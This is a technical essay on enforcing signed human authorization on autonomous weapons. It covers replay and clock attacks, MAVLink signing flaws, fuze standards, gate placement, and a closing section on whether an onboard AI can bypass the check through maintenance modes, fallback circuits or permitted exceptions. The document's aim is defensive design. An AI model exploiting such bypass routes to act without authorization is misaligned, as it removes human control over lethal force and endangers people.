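Someone with access to the drone can attack the record of past orders instead of the radio link. If they copy the memory before Monday's order and restore the copy on Friday, the counter reads 88212 again. Encrypting or signing the stored value doesn't prevent this replay, because the old copy was also correctly encrypted and signed. A counter kept in ordinary working memory is also vulnerable, because it returns to zero when the power goes off.

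Chepuri and Srivastava prove their replay protection only for a record that cannot roll back. They list stable storage, a monotonic counter or a trusted remote checkpoint as ways to prevent rollback, but a platform out of contact cannot reach a remote checkpoint. The counter should be inside the protected chip that verifies the signature. If it were on a separate memory chip, an attacker could swap that chip or feed the gate an old value over the connecting wires. Inside the protected chip, the circuit can allow only two operations, reading the number and increasing it. Some chips permanently burn a tiny fuse for each increase, so a counter with 256 fuses can accept 256 orders. That is plenty for a munition but perhaps not for a patrol boat with a long service life.

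The clock is harder to protect because it has to keep running while the platform is switched off. The gate can store the time of the latest signed order and reject any earlier clock setting. That prevents anyone from setting the clock back past that order, but it doesn't measure how long the power was off. If a depot technician disconnects a drone at 14:30 on Monday and reconnects it on Friday, and the clock resumes at 14:30 on Monday, the gate will accept a Monday order that the drone never received.

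So the clock needs its own battery and must record any interruption. After an interruption, the gate should treat all time-limited orders as expired until the owner sends a signed time in response to a fresh challenge. Without the challenge, someone could replay an old time message.

### MAVLink 2 on real drones

Many open-source drones exchange messages with ground stations using a protocol called MAVLink. Version 2 offers optional signing, in which a timestamp serves as both the clock and the counter. Under MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, each signed message carries this timestamp, in units of 10 microseconds since January 1, 2015, and a 48-bit code computed from the message, the timestamp and a 32-byte secret that the drone and ground station share. The drone rejects any message with an older timestamp than the last one from the same sender on the same link. For a sender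 it has not yet heard on that link, it accepts a timestamp up to one minute behind its own.

MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* requires all of a drone's radio channels to share one record of timestamps, because otherwise an attacker could record a command on one channel and replay it on another. The drone should also save its timestamp about once a minute and, after a restart, resume from the saved value or satellite time, whichever is later.

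*When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of command signing on a simulated 5G network, with scripts standing in for a real autopilot. An attacker who controlled a base station could rewrite unsigned commands on their way to the drone. In the test, signing blocked the altered commands without noticeable delay, but the drone rejected genuine commands when the researchers set the ground station's clock to January 1, 2020.

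The saved timestamp is a weak point in practice because ordinary use can roll it back. PX4, a widely used autopilot, writes it to a removable memory card during an orderly shutdown, but most users just pull the battery. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the timestamp then usually reverts to its value from when the key was last loaded. Until a satellite fix or a fresh signed message moves it forward, commands recorded after that loading can look new, which would help an attacker replay them.

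Attackers can also exploit satellite time. Colton, Oracevic and Dilek (2025), in *Timestamp Manipulation-Based GPS Spoofing Attacks on the MAVLink 2.0 Protocol*, attacked the protocol's signing scheme by manipulating GPS time, without knowing the secret key. They tested the attack in simulation and on hardware.

Many drones don't use signing. PX4 leaves it off by default, and *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) found it often disabled in MAVLink 2. In March 2026 a vulnerability notice, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), rated the lack of required authentication as critical. Even with signing on, removing PX4's memory card removes the key, and without a key PX4 accepts every message. A weapon's gate has to stay locked when its key or counter is missing.

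### Expiry against cancellation

Officials can cancel order 88213 before it expires by signing order 88214, which permits nothing. When the gate receives the new order, it advances its counter, drops the earlier permission and locks again. This needs no extra storage, but the message has to arrive, and an enemy can jam it.

A platform that receives no messages cannot determine whether its order still stands or someone has blocked the cancellation. If it is allowed to act until the order expires, it may carry out an order that no longer stands, but if it must stop without a fresh confirmation every ten minutes, anyone with a jammer can disarm it. Better cryptography does not remove this choice, because it cannot supply information the platform has not received.

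Suppose an uncrewed submarine leaves port on June 1 and stays submerged and out of contact for 30 days. Before it leaves, technicians set its clock and load an order that permits one torpedo attack on a named warship, inside a marked area, until the end of June 30. By then an ordinary quartz clock may be 52 seconds off, or about 90 seconds in cold water. That error barely affects an order lasting weeks, but it exceeds Galileo's 30-second limit on clock error. Unless the submarine carries a better oscillator, it will need Galileo's slower tags or a signed time from its owner when it surfaces.

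On June 12 the two governments agree to a ceasefire, and the officials sign a cancellation that afternoon, but the submarine cannot receive it. On June 25 the warship enters the area. The signature verifies, the counter shows the order is unused, the time is inside the window and the estimated position is inside the area. The gate releases the torpedo, and the attack breaks the ceasefire even though every part of the check worked.

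If the order had expired at the end of June 7, the gate would have stayed locked. But if the war had continued, the submarine would have been unable to attack for the remaining 23 days unless it came up for a new order and risked detection. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the officials withdraw an order. A seven-day order then has about a 7% chance of being void by its last day, and a 30-day order has a 26% chance.

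Some submarines can receive very-low-frequency radio through an antenna just below the surface. At 200 bits per second, an ML-DSA-87 signature takes about three minutes to arrive. The officials could therefore sign a 30-day order that requires a new confirmation every week, and the submarine could receive the confirmations without transmitting. It could then act on a withdrawn order for at most seven days instead of 30. But an enemy who destroyed the shore transmitter would, within a week, disarm every submarine that depended on it.

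## Putting the check in the fuze instead of the flight software

A correct decision by the gate achieves nothing if other electronics can bypass it and set off the warhead. On Drone 0417, the gate could be a program on the flight computer or part of the safe-and-arm device inside the bomb. This device is the part of the fuze that keeps the explosive from firing until the device has sensed the right conditions. Fuze engineers work under strict published rules for preventing accidents, and an order check inside the fuze would have to follow them.

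### How a fuze keeps a weapon safe

*Fuzes* (1994), a US Department of Defense handbook, gives a fuze three functions: safety, arming and firing. Safety means keeping the munition from going off in storage, handling or launch. Arming means sensing that someone has actually used the weapon and making it ready to fire. Firing means detecting when to set it off. The safe-and-arm device handles the first two.

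Warhead explosive is hard to set off, so designers start it with a chain of smaller charges. In one type of fuze, the first charge is so sensitive that heat or a hard knock can set it off. A solid barrier between it and the rest of the chain stops the detonation if it goes off by accident. Arming the fuze moves the barrier out of the way.

Many electronic fuzes have no barrier. They contain only insensitive explosives, which need a specific and powerful electrical pulse to set them off. Switches called energy breaks keep the fuze safe by preventing that energy from building up before arming. An order gate could control one of these switches, or lock the barrier in fuzes that have one.

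Either type arms when it senses a launch. In *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, a guide from the US Navy's weapons laboratory at China Lake, Fowler (1999) favors sensing conditions that occur at no other time in a weapon's life. The acceleration of a missile launch is nearly ideal. More than 175,000 devices from one Navy family that relies on it, begun in 1957, had entered service without a safety failure. Bombs are harder because little that happens to a falling bomb is unique to its release. For both missiles and bombs, the fuze also delays arming until the weapon is a safe distance from whoever launched it.

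### The published rules

The main US standard for fuze safety is the Department of Defense's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria For* (2017), or MIL-STD-1316F. Janow (2012) presented a draft of it in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*. Under the draft, a fuze needs at least two independent safety features, designed so that a single cause such as overheating is unlikely to disable both. The fuze may arm only after sensing conditions that occur during or after launch. The controls on arming must be functionally isolated from other processes in the weapon, and the logic that runs them may do nothing else.

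The draft usually requires electronic fuzes without a barrier to have at least three energy breaks, including at least one ordinary static switch and at least one dynamic break. A dynamic break passes energy only while a circuit keeps switching it, so it blocks the energy if it sticks.

The requirements for two independent features and for sensing the launch predate the draft; Fowler described both as established practice in 1999. The foreword to the standard the Department of Defense issued lists a new paragraph on logic functions and significant changes to energy breaks in barrier-free designs, but does not specify how many breaks. The figure of three breaks, the isolation rule and the dedicated-logic rule therefore rest on Janow's account of the draft. Three is at least plausible, since the generic electronic device in Fowler's guide already has three.

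NATO's counterpart to the US standard is STANAG 4187. Janow says the US revision was to incorporate the new requirements in the fourth edition of STANAG 4187. According to *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026), NATO promulgated the current version of the STANAG in June 2022, and work on Revision G of the US standard has started.

*Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), from the U.S. Army Combat Capabilities Development Command Armaments Center, gives the maximum accepted probability of a fuze arming early as 1 in 1,000,000 before launch, 1 in 10,000 before the weapon leaves its launch tube, and 1 in 1,000 before it reaches a safe distance. Nobody can test enough fuzes to demonstrate a one-in-a-million failure rate directly. But if two safety features are independent, engineers need only show that each fails at most once in 1,000 opportunities, then multiply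 the two rates.

### Four places for the gate

Suppose an attacker has taken over the software that flies Drone 0417 and wants to drop its bomb without an order. His chance of success depends on where the owner put the check for signed orders.

| Location of the gate | What compromised flight software could do | If someone moves the bomb to another aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer, which runs the AI and plans the strike | Send the arming command itself, or alter the gate if both share a computer | The gate stays behind |
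| Flight controller, which steers the aircraft | Alter or skip the gate, which is part of the same software | The gate stays behind |
| Weapon interface, between aircraft and bomb | Withhold orders or misreport position, but not arm the bomb without an order | The gate stays behind |
| Safe-and-arm device, inside the bomb | The same as for the weapon interface | The gate goes with the bomb |

The last two rows assume that the weapon has no other path to arming.

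The mission computer is the easiest place to put the gate because it already has a radio link, a clock, a position estimate and plenty of memory, and technicians can update it. But fuze engineers distrust such computers. Fowler considers a design in which the guidance computer signals to the fuze that a launch has occurred. The fuze can't distinguish a true signal from one sent by a malfunctioning computer, so the computer would need a safety failure rate of one in a million, which he says is too expensive in most cases.

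Janow's draft has a similar effect. If designers cannot isolate the safety features from other components, those components and their software count as part of the fuze and must meet the fuze standard. The mission computer, which runs the AI, could therefore come under fuze review if a gate on it controlled a safety feature. The owner would then find it hard to change the AI software as freely as the Fury's testers did.

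A gate on a separate flight controller protects against a misbehaving AI, as long as the AI cannot rewrite the controller's software or command the weapon directly. It does not protect against an attacker who controls the flight software.

The weapon interface is a better place for the check. SAE International's *AS5716A Standard Electrical and Logical Interface for Airborne Fuzing Systems* (2012) defines the power, signals and data that pass between a fuze and the rest of an airborne weapon. A gate on the aircraft's side of the connection could hold back arming power until an order passes verification, and the owner would pay for one gate per weapon station instead of one per bomb. But a faction with access to a depot could hang the same bombs on aircraft that have no gate.

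A gate in the safe-and-arm device travels with the bomb, and it fits Fowler's advice to keep safety features inside the device and make the device self-contained. But a fuze lacks much of the information the gate needs. It usually can't determine its own position, so it would have to rely on the flight computer's report that the drone is over the bridge. If officials had signed an order to bomb the bridge, an attacker who controlled that computer could use the order to bomb a hospital.

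Fowler describes a partial remedy for a related problem, in which the guidance computer adds unique sensor information to its coded signal and the fuze uses that information to check that the signal is genuine. The coding must be secure enough that a malfunctioning computer cannot produce it by mistake. To resist an attacker, a satellite receiver could sign each position with a key that the flight computer does not have. The fuze could then detect a position report that the flight computer had altered, although a false satellite signal would still give the receiver a wrong position.

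Power is another difficulty. *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* (Hughes, 2011) advises designers to power a fuze's safety logic as late in the launch as practical, because an electronic fuze without power is safe. The gate's clock needs power earlier than that, so the designer could put the clock and its battery on a separate chip that cannot arm anything.

### Accidents and opponents

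Safety means resistance to accidents, while security means resistance to an opponent. The one-in-a-million calculation is valid for safety because the two features are independent, so the failure of one does not make the other fail. But an opponent who has worked out how to defeat both features can do so every time, so multiplying their accident rates does not give the odds that the weapon will resist him.

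The two kinds of feature also need different tests. *A Low Voltage Command-Arm System for Distributed Fuzing* (Etheridge, 2015) proposed guidelines for fuzes that arm on coded electrical commands from another unit in the same weapon. Under these guidelines, engineers would send the fuze at least 100,000 randomly generated messages and monitor its safety features. Passing is good evidence that electrical noise will not arm the fuze, but the test does not cover someone who has learned the code.

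Hughes's rules for certain kinds of fuze memory have the same limitation. They require the fuze to check the memory's contents with a method at least as rigorous as CRC-16, a 16-bit checksum. Random corruption has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of going undetected by CRC-16. But someone who alters the memory deliberately can calculate a matching checksum, because the calculation involves no secret.

A faction of the owner's own forces can launch the weapon in the ordinary way, without defeating any safety features. The fuze will sense a real launch and arm as designed, because nothing in it depends on who gave the order. The issued MIL-STD-1316F makes its safety requirements mandatory, but cybersecurity appears in its foreword only as a subject of new advisory guidance. Nuclear weapons use strong links to guard against accidents and a separate mechanism, PALs, to prevent unauthorized use.

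The Armaments Center says the US boards that approve fuzes require intimate knowledge of how each one works. A signature check suits this part of safety review. Its owner can give the boards the complete design without weakening the check, because signing an order requires private keys that are not in the weapon.

### Whether a signed order can count as a safety feature

The rules seem not to allow a signed order to replace one of the two required safety features, although that would save a part. In Fowler's account, the two features must respond to different environments, and at least one of these must occur after the weapon starts to move. An action that starts a launch can count as an environment, but only if the resulting signal irreversibly commits the munition to completing the launch. The bridge order does not commit the munition in this way, because the drone could still circle for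 an hour and return with its bomb after the gate verified the order at 14:00.

The way safety reviewers treat software is another obstacle. Engineers estimate the chance of an accident with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure probabilities of individual parts. The Army review board's guidance assigns software and microprocessor logic failure probabilities near 100%, so the other parts have to bring the total below the limit. A signature check on a microprocessor would therefore do little or nothing to lower the estimated risk, even though the chance of guessing a valid signature is far smaller than one in a million.

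The signed order is then an additional condition, so the weapon arms only if the order passes verification and all the required safety features have also responded to a launch. If the gate breaks and approves everything, the fuze is still as safe from accidents as it was without a gate, unless the new parts have opened another path to arming. The review board would have to check for that.

Rules for remotely controlled fuzes may eventually cover signed orders, because if an operator can arm and disarm a drone by radio, someone has to decide how the fuze should authenticate those commands. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list a new US guideline, JOTP-057, for recoverable fuzing systems on armed drones. A NATO counterpart, STANAG 4809, was due for ratification in September 2026. JOTP-057 is optional, though, and MIL-STD-1316 remains mandatory. Review boards may also have little time to assess an unfamiliar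 component, because the US Secretary of War told them in a July 2025 memo to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones.

### The reliability cost

An additional condition is one more thing that can fail. Fowler gives a reliability requirement of up to 0.995 for a safe-and-arm device, which allows 50 failures among 10,000 weapons that should have armed. Suppose the owner adds a gate that wrongly refuses 0.1% of valid orders. The combined reliability is

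0.995 × 0.999 = 0.994,

so about 60 of the 10,000 weapons fail, ten more than before. To get back to 0.995, the rest of the device would have to reach 0.996, which means cutting its own failures from 50 to about 40.

In 1999 Fowler priced guided missiles at $50,000 to $1.5 million each. At those prices, ten extra duds among the 10,000 missiles waste $500,000 to $15 million, or $50 to $1,500 per missile. These figures exclude the harm done by targets that survive. Safe-and-arm devices cost roughly $500 to $15,000, so for some missiles the expected loss is a noticeable fraction of the device's price.

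Wrong refusals can come from a dead clock battery, a damaged counter or an identity that a technician entered incorrectly. Sensible precautions can also cause them. If a gate records an order as used before it arms the weapon, as *AuthGuard-R* does, a power loss between the two steps can lead it to reject the order as a replay. Resending an order fixes a temporary radio error but not a lost key.

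The average of ten duds also does not show whether failures would happen together. If faults occur at random, the owner loses ten weapons scattered across the stockpile. A faulty key update could make all 10,000 fail on the same day. A 1 in 1,000 chance of this also averages ten duds, but the owner could discover in the first hour of a war that the entire stockpile does not work. Loading updates in stages would limit this risk but would leave some weapons on the old key for longer.

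Engineers need about 2,300 independent trials with no refusals to show with 90% confidence that the gate wrongly refuses at most 0.1% of valid orders. Destructive tests on that scale would be far too expensive, and Fowler describes routine samples of only 15 devices from each production lot. Checking a signature destroys nothing, and if each check takes a tenth of a second, a test bench can run 2,300 in about four minutes. But repeated checks on a few new units reveal little about how a gate will behave after 20 years in storage and a violent launch.

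### Unalterable memory and changing keys

Fuze rules also make it hard to update a gate. According to Hughes, logic devices in a safety feature must not be reprogrammable, and their configuration must not be stored in memory that loses its contents without power. Designers must use the least complex device that can practically do the job, and they must disclose every function it contains. Hughes based his talk on the 2011 manual. The Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012) left that manual's requirements unchanged. A revision is in progress.

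Northrop Grumman's brochure *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* describes the rule as a ban on alterable memory and presents it as protection against hacking, because a fuze that nobody can reprogram has no programming interface to attack. This is an advantage over flight software, but an order gate needs some alterable memory. Its counter rises with each order, and the owner may need to replace a verification key or an entire signature scheme over a service life of 20 years or more.

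The conflict is smaller for data than for program logic. Electronic fuzes can already accept some settings, such as arming times, and Hughes wants designers to validate those settings robustly. He also wants every unit of an approved design to have an identical configuration, so a name such as "Drone 0417" would have to count as data. A counter made of one-way cells can change without becoming reprogrammable.

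Keys could work similarly. The manufacturer could store five LMS verification keys and include a one-way cell for retiring each. If someone stole the private key matching the first, the owner would send a signed message that permanently retired that verification key, and officials would switch to the second. Nobody could add a key. An attacker who could sign retirement messages could use them to disable the weapon but not to make it accept his own orders.

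Spare keys do not help if the signature scheme fails. The manufacturer could build in a second scheme, but this adds code to a device that should be as simple as possible, and the second scheme might fail too. Only replaceable software allows the owner to adopt a scheme that did not exist when the weapon was built.

A separate verification chip with its own energy break could reconcile these demands. The safety logic would stay fixed, and the verification chip would check its updates against a permanent key. Safety reviewers would assume that this chip approves every order and check that the remaining safety features still meet the one-in-a-million limit. Security reviewers would assume that a real launch has satisfied every safety feature and check that the weapon still cannot arm without a valid order. A bad update could disable the weapon or compromise the order check, but it could not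 weaken the protection against accidents.

Fowler warns that each function added to a safe-and-arm device makes a satisfactory design much harder to find and can draw attention away from safety. The verification chip could instead go in a neighboring module inside the weapon. The U.S. Army's *Guidelines For the Design of Low Voltage Command-Arm (LVCA) Distributed Fuzing Systems* (2019) calls for keeping safety features together when feasible, but permits separation if operational needs require it and the safety authorities agree. An order gate might be easier to get approved if it is not one of the required safety features. However, using two modules leaves an exposed connection between them, which gives someone who opens the weapon another place to attempt a bypass.

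### Gating the rocket motor

A missile with a locked warhead can still kill people if its motor fires, because it is heavy, fast and carrying fuel. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1901 Revision A* (2002) covers the safety of ignition systems separately from fuzes. It requires high-voltage ignition systems without a barrier to have at least two energy breaks, each controlled by an independent safety feature, to prevent arming until someone intends to launch. If the arming signal stops, the system must automatically return to a safe state. An order gate could also control an additional break in the ignition system.

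Blocking a missile before ignition is also less wasteful than blocking it in flight, because the missile stays on its launcher, where the crew can correct a clock or load the order again. A missile blocked after launch is lost, and an enemy may recover it along with its gate. An ignition gate would also prevent compromised flight software from firing every missile on board.

The ignition gate cannot replace the one in the warhead, because someone could remove the warhead and use it without the motor, and because the ignition gate cannot respond if the missile later leaves the approved area. If the owner fits both gates, and each independently refuses 0.1% of valid orders by mistake, the combined reliability falls to about 0.993. That is 20 more failures per 10,000 weapons, although about half leave a usable missile on the launcher.

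One verification chip could serve both gates and avoid the second set of refusals, but an attacker who defeated it would control both the motor and the warhead. Etheridge describes an earlier Army missile project that planned to include both warhead fuzing and motor ignition in its command-arm system. A propeller-driven drone has no rocket igniter to gate, and a weapon that needs no fuze has no place for either gate.

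## Platforms that can do harm without a warhead

A gate on the detonator controls only the harm that the explosive does. If Drone 0417 has no valid order, its bomb stays locked, but the drone can still crash into a bus or a fuel depot, or film a convoy and send the convoy's position to an artillery battery. Some platforms carry no explosive, so a gate on the detonator can't prevent any of the harm they do.

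### What a locked warhead leaves

Ramming needs only a moving platform. During a 2025 US Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials worked on a software glitch, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the accident. Small aircraft can also do damage by ramming. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) describes a man who lost sight of his drone while viewing the damage from a Los Angeles wildfire. The drone hit a firefighting plane and made a hole about 3 by 6 inches in the wing. The plane went out of service, and repairs cost at least $65,169.

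Wreckage from an intercepted drone or missile can still kill people. By March 31, 2026, the United Arab Emirates had intercepted 1,977 drones and 452 missiles in its war with Iran. Twelve people had died there by the next day, most of them from debris that fell after interceptions, according to MEED's *One killed and one injured in drone attacks on the UAE* (2026). MEED also reported that debris from a single drone killed one person and injured seven at Abu Dhabi's airport. Falling debris has also started fires at an oil industry site in the Emirati port of Fujairah (Arab News, *Drone debris causes fire at oil industry site*, 2026) and in an industrial zone in Ufa, Russia (Reuters, *Drone debris sparks industrial zone fire in Russia’s Ufa, governor says*, 2026).

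None of these reports separates the effects of explosive, fuel and impact, so they don't establish how dangerous the same drones would have been with locked warheads. But Ukrainian interceptor pilots told United24 Media that a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, might fail to detonate and still fall on a person or a house. They try to hit its warhead so that it explodes in the air.

Some interceptors are built to destroy their targets by collision. Russia's Defense Ministry says its Yolka drone has no warhead and destroys other drones by flying into them, according to TASS's *Yolka UAV is highly effective interceptor*. Janes (2026) reports that another Russian interceptor, the Sokol-I, can use either impact or a warhead, so a detonator gate would control only one of its two methods. Large missiles use collision too. The Missile Defense Agency's *Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD)*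 describes a US system that destroys ballistic missile warheads by hitting them. Airpower researcher Justin Bronk says in RUSI's *Russian drone skewers Ukrainian aircraft in mid-air* (2026) that the main advantage of ramming without explosives is that the owner may be able to recover and reuse the drone. If so, owners have a financial reason to buy weapons that a detonator gate cannot control.

A platform can also do harm without touching its target or using a detonator. RNTF reported suspected Russian naval jamming in the Netherlands, and an uncrewed ship could carry a jammer too. A laser on such a ship could blind a pilot or burn through a small drone.

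An unarmed surveillance drone can be as deadly as an armed one when it guides someone else's fire. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) describes Russian commanders who watch live drone video and direct individual soldiers by radio. Russian drones with satellite links also reportedly helped an Iskander ballistic missile destroy Ukrainian rocket launchers. An order gate on the missile could require separate approval for that strike, but an ordinary artillery shell fired at the same coordinates would have no gate.

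The US Navy's planned uncrewed ship, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, will start with this kind of work. Its first payloads are for surveillance, targeting, countering enemy surveillance and information operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). Missiles are likely to follow. Uncrewed platforms can already launch other weapons. Army Recognition (2026) reported in April that a Ukrainian interceptor launched from an uncrewed boat had shot down a Shahed. Each such weapon would need a gate that travels with it, as Drone 0417's bomb does.

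### The energy of a moving platform

An object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy

*E* = ½*mv*².

A 200-kilogram drone flying at 50 meters per second has ½ × 200 × 50² = 250,000 joules of kinetic energy. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, so the drone's kinetic energy equals that released by about 60 grams of TNT. Army Recognition puts the Shahed's warhead at 30 to 50 kilograms, at least 500 times that mass. On a drone with a warhead that size, a detonator gate controls nearly all the energy available for an attack, apart from the fuel.

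USNI News' *Report to Congress on Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) covers an earlier Navy plan for uncrewed ships of 1,000 to 2,000 tons. A 2,000-tonne ship moving at 10 meters per second has 100 megajoules of kinetic energy, equivalent to about 24 kilograms of TNT. At 25 knots, the minimum speed the Navy wants for its main new design, it would have 165 megajoules, or about 40 kilograms of TNT. That is comparable to the energy of a Shahed's warhead, but no fuze controls its release.

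The comparison with TNT doesn't account for where the energy goes. An explosion in the open spreads in every direction, while a collision can concentrate its force on a few square inches of wing. The damage also depends on how hard the object is. Ohio State University's *Study finds drones more damaging than bird strikes to planes* describes research for the US aviation regulator in which drones could do more structural damage than birds of the same weight at the same speed. A drone's motors and battery are much harder than a bird.

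The danger a collision poses to a ship can depend more on where the hole is than on the energy of the impact. The U.S. Navy's *Supplemental Preliminary Inquiry and Line of Duty Determination* describes how the underwater part of a container ship's bow punctured the destroyer USS Fitzgerald below the waterline in 2017. According to The Maritime Executive, the hole was about 13 by 17 feet and opened two compartments to the sea, and seven sailors died in the flooding. The container ship was many times heavier than a 2,000-tonne uncrewed ship, which would probably make a smaller hole, but even a much smaller hole below the waterline can flood a compartment.

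The TNT figure can also overstate the damage, because some of the energy remains as motion. If the 2,000-tonne ship hits a stationary 8,000-tonne warship at 10 meters per second and the two move off together, they travel at 2 meters per second and keep 20 of the 100 megajoules. If we ignore the water around the hulls, the other 80 go into bending and tearing metal.

The calculation does not include fuel. Ten kilograms of gasoline releases about 440 megajoules when it burns, more than 1,700 times the drone's kinetic energy. It burns far more slowly than TNT explodes, but at an oil depot it may start a much larger fire.

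### Other places for a gate

A launch gate covers every kind of harm, because a platform that never launches cannot ram, spy or fall on anyone. As with a missile's ignition gate, a wrong refusal leaves the platform safely on the ground, but the gate has no control after launch. On an interceptor, the gate must also act fast, since Ukrainian crews can launch one in roughly 30 seconds. Sending an ML-DSA-87 signature at 2,400 bits per second would take half that time, and officials would also need time to decide. Officials would probably have to sign an order in advance that covers any hostile drone in an area for several hours, which leaves the choice of target to the crew or the software.

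For ships and ground robots, the equivalent is a gate on engine start. It prevents unauthorized departures, but mechanics also need to run engines, and soldiers may need to move a vehicle away from a fire. For these cases, the owner could allow low power without an order. Refusing a restart is more dangerous, because a drone whose engine stops in flight has little time to restart it, and a ship that cannot restart drifts. The gate should therefore check the order at departure and allow restarts until the mission ends, although it then has no control over the voyage.

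A limit on propulsion makes collisions less severe. Halving the 2,000-tonne ship's speed to 5 meters per second cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, equal to 6 kilograms of TNT. But the limit doesn't prevent surveillance or jamming, and a fixed-wing drone falls if it flies too slowly. At an altitude of 1,000 meters, a 200-kilogram drone has about 2 megajoules of gravitational energy, eight times its kinetic energy at 50 meters per second. Air resistance would absorb some of this energy during a fall, but cutting the engine over a town could still do more harm than letting the drone fly on. A ship that wrongly loses power stays afloat, but another vessel may run into it, as the California test showed.

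Geographic limits keep a platform out of places where nobody has approved its use. They do not prevent ramming inside the permitted area, and a missile, jammer or camera can reach across the boundary. They also rely on the platform's position estimate, which an enemy can falsify. If a false signal makes a drone appear to be outside its area, the gate has to make it turn back, circle or land, and any of these could be the wrong response. A ship at the real boundary may need to cross it to avoid a collision.

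Locking the sensors would prevent much surveillance and make it harder to hit moving targets. But a moving platform also uses its sensors to avoid obstacles, and a ship travelling at 25 knots would endanger everyone nearby if its radar and cameras were locked by mistake. The owner could leave the navigation sensors on and lock only a zoom camera or a laser that marks targets. This works less well at sea, because the Navy wants its ships to identify other vessels on their own to follow the collision rules, and the same ability is useful for choosing a vessel to attack.

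A gate on the data link can keep video and target coordinates from leaving the platform. In the best-documented example, SpaceX decided in early 2026 to block Russian use of Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine. Meduza reports that any terminal that exceeds 90 kilometers per hour for two minutes reboots, and Ukraine's Defense Ministry keeps a list of terminals that may connect. DroneXL (2026) reports that fixed-wing attack drones lose their connection in flight, that slower drones should be largely unaffected, and that registered Ukrainian brigades can have the speed limit lifted.

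The block seems to have worked. Institute for the Study of War (2026) found that it was already weakening Russia's ability to target Ukrainian supplies. However, it affects only systems that depend on the link. A drone at 50 meters per second can fly 6 kilometers in the two minutes before the reboot, and one that flies to fixed coordinates may not need a connection. Russian troops can also switch to fiber-optic cables and radio relays. SpaceX approves only the terminal, so a registered unit can use its link for any attack.

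Starlink has also cut off legitimate users. Ukrainian soldiers complained of trouble reconnecting newly registered terminals, and Ukrainian units reportedly lost their Starlink-based command system when they entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Meduza also reports that SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk had coverage disabled in Crimea to prevent an attack on Russia's fleet, though Musk says it was never switched on there. An onboard link gate could do less damage by blocking only outgoing video and target data. If it blocked incoming messages too, officials could not cancel an order.

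### Why movement is harder to gate

A warhead detonates once, and until then the safe choice is to do nothing. Jammers, lasers and guns are similar, because a gate can cut their power or block their trigger without endangering the platform. Movement is different because it is continuous. If a flight controller adjusts its motors 100 times a second, it sends 720,000 sets of commands in a two-hour flight, too many for officials to sign individually. They can sign limits on speed, area and time instead, but the gate must then check every command against those limits, using trustworthy measurements of speed and position.

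The gate also needs a safe response when a command breaks the limits, and stopping is often unsafe. The Navy wants its new ships to avoid collisions in poor visibility and when they are not allowed to transmit, and to continue their mission safely if they lose contact. A gate that stopped the engines whenever a confirmation failed to arrive would violate that requirement.

The hardest problem is that harmful and harmless movements can be identical. A turn that avoids one boat may ram another. At 25 knots, a ship covers the last 500 meters to its target in 39 seconds, and before that it may appear to be overtaking. A ban on going within 500 meters of other vessels would prevent ramming, but it would also prevent docking, refueling and most work in a harbor. If the owner allows exceptions for these, a compromised onboard AI could exploit them. If another boat comes too close, the gate has to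 permit any maneuver needed to get the ship away.

A ground robot is easier to gate than a ship or an aircraft because it can usually stop safely, though not when it is carrying a wounded soldier or blocking a road. A one-tonne robot moving at 5 meters per second has only as much kinetic energy as the energy in 3 grams of TNT, but it can still crush someone.

The table gives rough estimates of how much of each platform's potential harm a locked gate could prevent. The loitering munition circles until it finds a target, then dives into it with a built-in warhead. The interceptor kills by collision, the ship has surveillance equipment and a jammer but no missiles, and the ground robot has a machine gun. The launch column applies only before departure, and the geographic column applies only to harm outside the permitted area.

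| Platform | Detonator | Launch or engine start | Speed limit | Geographic limit | Sensors | Data link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-carrying drone | Most | Nearly all | Little | Most | Some: moving targets | Some: target data |
| Loitering munition | Most | Nearly all | Little | Most | Most, unless it has fixed coordinates | Some: remote control |
| Interceptor | None | Nearly all | Most: it cannot catch its target | Most | Most: it cannot home in | Some: remote control |
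| Uncrewed ship | None | Some: it can still spy and jam in port | Some: ramming | Some: ramming | Some: surveillance | Some: surveillance |
| Ground robot | None | Some: it can still shoot while parked | Little | Most | Most: it cannot aim | Most, if an operator aims the gun |

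## Whether the onboard AI can get round the check

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamper proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. An order gate does the same job, with the onboard AI in place of the untrusted programmer.

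### Applying Anderson's requirements to a gate

Anderson described a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, which did the work with that limit switched off, so the hardware's check did not run every time. The operating system could not count as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze completely, and testers had already broken into it.

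A weapon could have the same flaw. Suppose the energy for the detonator normally passes through the gate, but a maintenance mode has its own route. An AI that can switch on that mode can fire without an order. A backup circuit that takes over when the gate crashes creates the same flaw, and Chepuri and Srivastava warn against running an AI's raw command when the check fails. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a check on software agents that make payments or run programs. The check works only if the software running the agent calls it before every action. A weapon designer can avoid that dependence by routing the firing energy through a switch that only the gate controls.

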